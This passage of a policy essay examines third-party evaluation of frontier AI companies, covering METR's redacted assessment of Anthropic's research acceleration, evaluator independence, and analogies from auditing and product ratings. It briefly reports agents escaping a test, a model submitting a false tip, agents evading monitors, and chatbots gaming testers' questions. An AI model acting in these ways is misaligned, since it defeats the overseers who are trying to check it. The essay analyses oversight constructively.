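That interval assumes METR chose the right way to analyze the scores. When METR tried other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. With models from all developers included, it was 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which made the recent rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated, meaning that models get nearly everything right and the scores have little room to rise.

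METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that is right and Anthropic now works at twice its old speed, it would have reached about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life".

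Anthropic also dropped a check METR had planned of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so partway through the inquiry, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question. Yet Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators as a way to verify commitments. METR could at least tell the public that the check did not happen.

### What readers can still check

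Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR says it freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help its competitors move faster.

This reason is serious, because anyone worried about a race between AI companies should not want METR to publish a guide to faster research. Most of the redactions might also be acceptable under the Forum's letter, which allows them for intellectual property and public safety. A company can therefore accept the minimum conditions, give up its veto and still remove most of the evidence from a report.

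METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in methods rather than in computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR accepts that the public must rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous, and readers cannot reinterpret data they do not have. According to METR, much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

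The loss from redaction is worst for questions about the future. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists among METR's central conclusions that nobody has observed a bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve their successors, less than a year away. That extrapolation depends heavily on the absence of bottlenecks, and Anthropic redacted the details about them.

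Readers can still argue about the explanation. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Karthik Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that this extra power deserves some of the credit. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>,

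where labor includes the work that AI does. If labor alone grows, it has to rise about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If research compute grows in step with it, each only has to double. Doubling labor alone would then speed progress up by about 46% (2<sup>0.55</sup> ≈ 1.46), which is less than half of the total increase. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

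METR's confidence about training compute does not settle the disagreement, because experiment compute is a different quantity. Tadepalli's result depends on how much Anthropic actually expanded its research compute. The disagreement is useful because it identifies a figure METR could ask for on its next visit.

Readers can also compare the published estimate with the threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated when overall progress is, or looks set to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

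Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she concluded from the public text that Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold already. Anthropic had stated that week, in a filing for investors, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The central estimate is near 2 and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so the public evidence is compatible with either view. It is strong enough that Anthropic should explain why it thinks the threshold is still ahead.

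Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this assessment. A second evaluator could read the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees, without exposing secrets to competitors. Anthropic could also set a date for releasing what it withheld, since a research method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in two years.

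### What evaluators have published against a company's wishes

Access would be worth little if evaluators published only good news, but METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have included criticism. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

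METR mainly criticized a survey of how people used the model, citing its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. METR published this original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what METR thought of the report it first received.

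The next case shows more clearly why outsiders should read the private version of a company's report. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher than 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

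The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the sentence would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was that the company remained below its own threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

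Companies have also given up some control over the text of evaluators' reports, at least formally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and decided which non-public facts it could disclose. As recently as September 1, Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final wording. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can require certain cuts but cannot block a report.

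Even so, METR acknowledged in November that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Depending on that access makes an evaluator's right to publish less secure.

### GovAI's proposed design

GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI policy, proposed a fuller scheme on September 21, before any of these agreements existed. In GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Jacob Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies start at once with at least three areas: how they monitor AI agents working inside the company, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. These choices look sound given that in July OpenAI's agents got out of a test and Anthropic's model submitted a false tip.

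Working on site is also more secure. Evaluators can examine sensitive material under the company's own controls, so fewer copies of weights and documents have to leave the company.

OpenAI's four agreements cover alignment thoroughly and monitoring in part, through Apollo's work and METR's planned assessment. None focuses mainly on what agents are permitted to do, even though excessive permissions can turn a model's mistake into an accident.

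GovAI also wants assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. METR's review of Anthropic's July 15 models appeared 113 days later, on November 5. If Anthropic really is progressing at twice its old speed, it made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months. A visit of six weeks or four months can produce a good report that goes out of date just as quickly. By GovAI's standard, Anthropic's ongoing arrangement with METR is better than such a visit, provided METR reports often enough.

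A quarterly report is still too slow for an emergency, so GovAI also asks for clear escalation mechanisms. If an evaluator finds that agents are evading a monitor, someone with the power to stop them should know by the next day. Transluce's route to a board committee is a start, although OpenAI and Transluce designed it for disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions of the work. A better agreement would name the person to call, set a deadline for that person to respond, and specify when the evaluator may warn people outside the company.

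### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. The comparison holds for access, since an examiner who spends months in a bank learns how it actually makes loans, much as METR learned how Anthropic's researchers use AI.

Examiners of national banks in the US can proceed even when the bank objects. Federal law lets them look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the regulators behind them can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. A bank cannot cancel part of an examination halfway through, as Anthropic did with the check on its computing power. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. He also considers METR too small and too close to the company.

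Gyges is right about authority, since METR has no power to make Anthropic do anything, but his conclusion goes too far. METR told the public that the evidence in one risk report was inadequate and that Anthropic may have passed a warning threshold. US bank examiners normally cannot disclose such findings, because regulators keep examination reports and ratings confidential.

Keeping reports confidential does less harm in banking than it would in AI, because a regulator with legal powers reads the full report. No such regulator reads METR's unredacted evidence about Anthropic. If AI companies want the comparison with banks to hold, they could start by giving the unredacted evidence to a government body that can act on it.

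## Who pays the assessor, and how independence fails

When a company removes most of the evidence from a published assessment, readers have to rely on the assessor's judgment. Relying on it is easier if the assessor loses nothing by reaching an unwelcome conclusion. But every assessor needs funding, and the funder can usually withdraw it.

### Six ways to pay for assessments

Consumer Reports gets most of its income from subscriptions. It takes no advertising and buys the products it tests, so manufacturers have little leverage over it. But relying on readers pushes it to cover things they might buy. Readers would probably pay to learn which chatbot is best at tax questions, but few would subscribe for news of an unreleased model. Consumer testers also earn a little from sellers. Consumer Reports gets a commission when readers buy through links on its site, and Which? charges companies to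 display its Best Buy logo, so both have a mild interest in finding something to recommend.

Hospitals and other members pay for ECRI's full reports, and ECRI also has government contracts, such as the one with the FDA. It bars its staff from owning stock in medical device or drug companies and from consulting for them. These rules protect it from the influence of manufacturers but not of hospitals. ECRI would probably lose some members if it published a list of the ten most careless hospitals.

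Donors pay for most of METR's work. Its listed funders include foundations such as Pew and Packard, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, so it can displease a company without losing a grant. But it still has to interest donors, and those who worry about losing control of AI may not pay for work on AI systems that give bad medical advice.

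AI companies give METR "significant free tokens". Tokens are the units of text by which companies charge for their models. An evaluator that plans its research around free use of a model would have to cut back that research if the company withdrew that access. Companies could reduce this pressure by giving every qualified evaluator the same allowance under a published rule.

An assessor can also charge the company it assesses, as financial auditors do. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues for fair pay for evaluators, on the model of larger, well-established industries. It is odd for charities to subsidize safety checks on very rich companies, and donations may not grow as fast as the work. But an assessor who wants its contract renewed may go easy on the company.

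With a common fund, companies pay in and somebody else chooses the assessors. The closest example in AI is the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in 2023 with more than $10 million, but it makes research grants and does not pay for regular audits.

| Source of income | Example | Whom the assessor can least afford to offend | What it may neglect |
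|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Consumer Reports | Readers | Dangers in things nobody can buy |
| Memberships and contracts | ECRI | Hospitals and government agencies | Failings of its own members |
| Grants | METR | Donors | Hazards that donors find unimportant |
| Free computing | METR | The companies that supply it | Work that needs a model the company withholds |
| Fees from the assessed company | Financial auditors | The client | Anything that might lose the client |
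| Common fund | AI Safety Fund | Whoever runs the fund | Whatever the fund's managers leave out |

### Enron and the 737 MAX

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Refusing to approve Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

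Enron's $52 million was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the partners in Houston who handled the account depended on it far more than Andersen as a whole, which did not depend on it. This matters for how companies define independence. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, one of the evaluators it has chosen, is far too big to depend on Anthropic. But in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. The people who evaluate Anthropic may have nothing to do with that business, but Accenture should publish who they are and what their bonuses depend on.

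In Boeing's case, the assessors were the company's own employees. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let certain employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf, partly because the agency lacked the staff and the employees knew the aircraft. Boeing paid them and decided their promotions. Their work covered the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees with this authority perceived potential undue pressure.

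An AI company's own safety testers are in much the same position. They know the models better than anyone outside the company, so ignoring their work would be wasteful. But a government that relies on it needs enough experts of its own to redo the most important parts.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix auditors' incentives comes from industrial pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a randomized trial with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year, and the plants chose and paid their own auditors. Because the regulator could close a plant that broke pollution limits, managers had good reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

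The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 of them carried on as before, while 233 came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor got a fixed fee from a central pool. It was high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
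- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks closely.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old rules wrongly showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%, which would leave roughly 6% of readings false in this way.

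Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules but kept misreporting at the others, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. If emissions followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a plant from the middle of the distribution to about the 42nd percentile. The researchers achieved this modest improvement by changing how auditors worked, without tightening any limit. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

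The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got them as a package. A simple inequality suggests why they work well together. A false report pays the auditor when

*g* > *p* × *L*,

where *g* is the gain from a false report, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the loss if that happens. Suppose leniency wins an auditor $1 million of repeat business, and back-checks catch one false report in five. The loss then has to exceed $5 million to deter the auditor, which is more than many small firms are worth. Random assignment and a pooled fee bring *g* close to zero, because the plant can neither rehire the auditor nor cut the fee. Even occasional back-checks with small penalties may then be enough.

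### What would carry over to AI

AI companies could copy the central pool immediately. Random assignment is harder because there are so few assessors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve members, and they have different specialties. Excluding those with a conflict of interest or without the right skills might leave two or three, and the company could guess which one would be assigned.

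Back-checks are harder still for AI. An engineer can check an emissions reading by putting a second probe in the chimney, but no instrument measures whether a model would deceive its developer. METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make the kind of standardized claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute.

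A second team could still recheck parts of an assessment by grading a random sample of the same transcripts or rerunning some tests on a stored copy of the model. If the first assessor found misconduct in 1% of 1,000 transcripts and the second found it in 4% of the same ones, someone would have to explain the difference. Agreement between the teams would be weaker evidence than it was in Gujarat, since both might miss the same thing. A second team also couldn't check a conclusion such as "catastrophic risk is low" this way, because there is no measurement behind it to compare.

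AI evaluators also have reasons to be lenient that pooled funding can't remove. They may want to keep their access, get a job at the company or stay on good terms with friends who work there.

### The dispute over METR's ties

Gyges made this case against METR in September 2026. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and that METR would probably have to do the same if the law held it to an accountant's standard.

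Gyges also questions METR's funding. The free tokens are probably worth millions of dollars. METR split off from a research center funded by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR seems to have mostly cut its direct tie with Coefficient, but it recently got $10 million from a Coefficient-funded program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

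The last complaint is about size. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.

The best evidence of METR's independence is its published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, which a captured evaluator would have had reason to leave out. METR is small, but a small team with the right records can test a specific claim, and financial auditors also check only a sample of a client's transactions. Such a team cannot notice everything that goes wrong in a company of thousands, and neither can any other evaluator that exists today.

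The objection about social ties is much harder to answer. People who understand how companies train frontier models have mostly learned it at those companies or from friends there, so a rule as strict as those for accountants would disqualify much of the field. The ties are still not harmless, and a record of published criticism cannot show what an evaluator decided not to write. As late as October 20, METR published a review that Anthropic had the right to veto. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic made no redactions and that its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. But writers who know that a company can veto their work may soften a draft beforehand.

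Friendship and free tokens would bias METR in Anthropic's favor, so its criticisms of the company are credible. Readers should be more skeptical of its reassurances, such as the one in November about Anthropic's July models. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result, which METR should do because it would be cheap.

### Gaps in the conflict rules

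Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would trust the assessment materially less. This is a good test, but it depends heavily on what staff think to write down.

AEF-1, the Forum's standard terms, includes a checklist on evaluators' independence, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in it. Evaluators have to state whether any of their staff work for the company, or a direct competitor, during the evaluation. They can truthfully answer "no" if someone left the company last month or is discussing a job there. METR correctly recorded "no" for its evaluation at Anthropic, although one member of its team was discussing a job with the company. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same report, but a reader who relied on the checklist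 would have missed them. In another case, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that assessed OpenAI, but the checklist for that report does not show the researcher's previous job.

Older fields have closed these gaps. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. American heart associations count a panelist's ties to any company that makes a competitor to a product under discussion. The panelist may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations affected by those ties.

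The rule about competitors is relevant to Goodfire, which now works inside OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, a company should not have to wonder whether a rival has invested in its assessor, especially when the assessor studies the inside of its models.

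Bak-Coleman's larger complaint is about the whole network, in which rich people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if BP and Shell were the companies and an oil-funded charity paid the inspectors. The comparison is a little unfair to METR, whose donors include public bodies and foundations with no obvious stake in AI. But it exposes a weakness in the plan to have several evaluators check one another. If they share funders, advisers and friends, they may also overlook the same problems, and four reports that agree could provide little more evidence than one.

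### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company depend on its staff to tell them where to look. At the start of October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said its own inquiry had confirmed that three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, as first reported by the Wall Street Journal and repeated in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). Forlini's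 *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said there had been a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but gave no details and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they went beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders or leaked a story about OpenAI's models to the press. They call the investigation unprecedented and say internal policies were "being developed in real time".

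The letter gives different explanations for the other two. Balesni was negotiating with other companies about keeping models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked to have that access removed when she no longer needed it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she reported this within minutes.

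Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule in good faith while the rules are changing. OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets, and it may have evidence it cannot publish without exposing them. But it could have given its reasons to the three people in writing, or to an outside arbiter.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed new agreements with METR and three other organizations in November. But staff may be less candid with METR long after the firings. An engineer who knows about a broken monitor now has to weigh telling METR against the risk of losing their job, and METR will not know when someone decides to stay silent. The letter's most practical request is for clear written rules on how staff may work with outside safety organizations.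 OpenAI should want those rules too if it believes the three broke the old ones.

The case also shows how small the field is. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which now assesses OpenAI, and Wang had led a team at AISI.

### Assigning, accrediting and inspecting the assessors

Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies, including disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose own work such rules would govern.

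**Cooling-off periods** are the quickest to introduce. After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top finance executives had worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. A long ban would do more harm in AI than in accounting, because someone who left OpenAI four years ago knows little about how it trains models today. A one-year ban with disclosure going back four years would be a reasonable compromise. Evaluators who start discussing a job with the company should leave the assessment immediately, which would cause almost no disruption because a colleague can take over.

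**Pooled fees** would need a levy that companies cannot withhold when they dislike a report. The levy could depend on a company's revenue or computing power, but not on the findings. A voluntary pool would be better than direct payment, though a company that supplied a third of the money could still do a lot of damage by leaving.

Having a public body assign assessors would remove their incentive to please the client, but companies would probably resist. After credit rating agencies gave top marks to mortgage investments that later collapsed, the US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign agencies to issuers, who normally choose and pay them. Congress reduced the plan to a study, and no such board exists. AI companies have a better objection than the issuers had, because an embedded assessor sees secrets valuable to competitors and foreign governments. The public body could address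 this concern by choosing from a list of vetted assessors and letting the company reject one, with published reasons. Nonrenewable three-year terms would give assessors time to learn the company's systems and no reason to please it in the hope of another contract.

Accreditation would give the public body its list of assessors. Brundage and colleagues suggest several tiers, with endorsements for specialties. Testing methods are unsettled, so an accreditor that required particular tests would probably keep bad ones in use. It could begin with assessors' conduct, checking that they disclose conflicts of interest, keep their evidence and report limits on their access. Accreditation should apply only to assessors with inside access, so that a group like Which? can test a chatbot's answers about savings accounts without a license.

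**A public inspector** would check the assessors' work. Brundage and colleagues model the inspector on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal. The PCAOB inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. A compulsory fee on those companies provides most of its funding, so the audit firms it inspects do not pay for it directly.

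PCAOB staff estimated that 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 had serious deficiencies, although inspectors tend to pick riskier audits. Inspectors' independence is also at risk when they can take jobs at the firms they inspect. KPMG, one of the four biggest audit firms, hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of audits due for inspection, and KPMG staff used such information to improve their paperwork before inspections. KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty in 2019.

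A body that inspects AI assessors would start small, with perhaps a dozen to inspect. Its most valuable power would be to read the evidence that companies redact from public reports and state whether it supports the assessor's conclusion. It would have to recruit people who know frontier AI well enough to do this, and most of them now work for the companies or the evaluators.

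## What makes companies act on the findings

A company can ignore an assessor's report even if the assessor has secure funding, no conflicts of interest and good evidence. ECRI, Which? and METR cannot order anyone to fix anything, so they depend on other people to use their findings. Customers may switch to a safer product, or the maker may improve its product for fear of losing them. A retailer or a hospital chain can refuse to buy, an insurer can charge more for cover, a regulator can open a case, and an injured person can cite the finding in court.

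Researchers have found that public ratings of restaurants, heart surgeons and cars changed behavior in all three cases, but not always for the better.

### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving each restaurant a letter-grade card after its health inspection, and most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display it. Inspectors had visited for years, but restaurants had not posted the results in their windows for customers to see.

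*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspections, revenue and hospital admissions before and after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards. Inspection scores rose by about 5% where display was compulsory and 4% where it was voluntary. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene. Afterwards, compulsory display raised revenue by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one, while those with a C lost about 1%. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, a figure officials elsewhere often cited when they adopted grades.

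The 20% estimate has not held up. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) used hospital data going back to 1983 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California in the years before the cards. Illness was already falling when the first card went up. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same "effect" there. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that hospital admissions did fall compared with central and northern California, but they found no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. The critics answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding just two earlier years of data removes the evidence for any effect.

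The critics have the better case, but they did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the grades probably did influence where people ate. Jin and Leslie had, however, relied on the hospital data to show that inspectors had not simply become more lenient once a B could cost a restaurant money. Without those data, it is unclear how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens.

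A rating's influence also depends on how people see it. In San Francisco, posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. An explicit alert on the worst restaurants reduced it by a further 9%, and a restaurant that had received one alert was less likely to get another. ChatGPT does not show users its Which? score, so AI ratings probably influence users less than a hygiene card in a restaurant window does.

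### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and individual surgeons' rates in 1992, the year Pennsylvania started publishing both. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of danger that aren't in the data.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 fairly healthy patients, each with a 2% risk of death, and 20 very ill patients, each with a 10% risk. The expected number of deaths is 3.6. If the surgeon turns the very ill patients away, the published death rate falls from 3.6% to 2%. But if 20% of the patients turned away die without surgery, expected deaths among the original 100 rise to 5.6.

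To find out whether something like this had happened, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied almost 1.8 million heart attacks among elderly Americans between 1987 and 1994. They compared trends in the two states with those elsewhere. They followed all the patients, including those who had no surgery, so surgeons could not improve the results by refusing people.

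Bypass surgery became more common in the two states, but only among healthier patients. Among sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital in the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, with a significant increase among sicker patients in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. One benefit was that more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues concluded that the ratings did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

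Earlier studies had looked only at people who had the operation and found large improvements, and Dranove and colleagues also found improvements when they did the same. A rating can therefore seem to work by its own measure while the people it should protect are worse off.

An AI company can copy the surgeons by making its chatbot refuse difficult questions. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide won't give a suicidal teenager bad advice, but it also won't refer them to a helpline. Testers should count unhelpful refusals as failures. Which? did not do this for the questions that Google's AI Overviews left unanswered.

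### Crash tests and the passenger's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, introduced a new crash test in 2012. The driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour, so the impact largely bypasses the strongest part of the frame. At first about 10% of models earned a good rating and 40% a poor one, but now almost all earn a good rating.

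IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) matched the ratings to frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, adjusting for vehicle type and weight and for driver characteristics. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal. IIHS was assessing its own program, and cars with good ratings may have been better in other ways. However, the data covered all frontal crashes, not just the kind in the test, so the benefit in that kind of crash is probably larger.

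Some manufacturers strengthened only the side of the vehicle that IIHS tested. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) describes small overlap crashes on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had a good rating on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. In the Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed 13 inches farther into the passenger's side than into the driver's. IIHS had encouraged companies to fix the driver's side first, so this was not quite cheating. It later added a passenger-side test, and almost all models now do well on that too.

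| Rating | Easiest way to a better result | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant hygiene | Clean the kitchen or get a lenient inspector | Unproven |
| Deaths after bypass surgery | Operate on healthier patients | Worse for sicker patients |
| Driver-side crash test | Strengthen the driver's side | Fewer deaths among drivers |

The crash test worked better than the surgery ratings because a carmaker cannot choose an easier crash. To score well, it has to build a car that protects the dummy, and such a car usually protects a person too. Even so, carmakers improved only what the test measured until IIHS extended it.

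An AI company that trains its chatbot on a tester's published questions is like a carmaker that strengthens only the side of the car used in the crash test. The tester can respond as IIHS did, by broadening the test, in this case with new topics, longer conversations and other languages each year. Leslie himself cautioned that health insurers might pursue the best grade even if its criteria were not ideal (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

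### PIRG's tests of AI toys

The best-documented case of companies acting on an outside test of AI involves toys. Murray, Cross and colleagues' *Trouble in Toyland 2025* was the first edition of the US PIRG Education Fund's annual toy survey to include AI toys. The consumer group examined four, including Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. The National (2025) reported that the bear gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations of more than ten minutes.

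OpenAI, whose technology powered FoloToy's Kumma bear, suspended the company for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then suspended sales of all its toys and began a safety audit of the whole range. All this happened within days of the report, without an order from any regulator.

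In March 2026, PIRG reported that more than 20 toys still ran on chatbot models meant for adults. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG's researchers had built their own teddy bear chatbot in 15 minutes, and developers typically needed only an email address and a credit card to get access to the models.

In November 2026 PIRG tested seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first test, but its Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. A new toy, the GoLabs AI Panda, listed ten places to look for knives around the house.

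Without the retest, parents could not have told FoloToy's repair from Alilo's. The contrast also suggests that losing a supplier and all sales gives a company a stronger reason to act than bad publicity does, although two toys are far too few to prove it.

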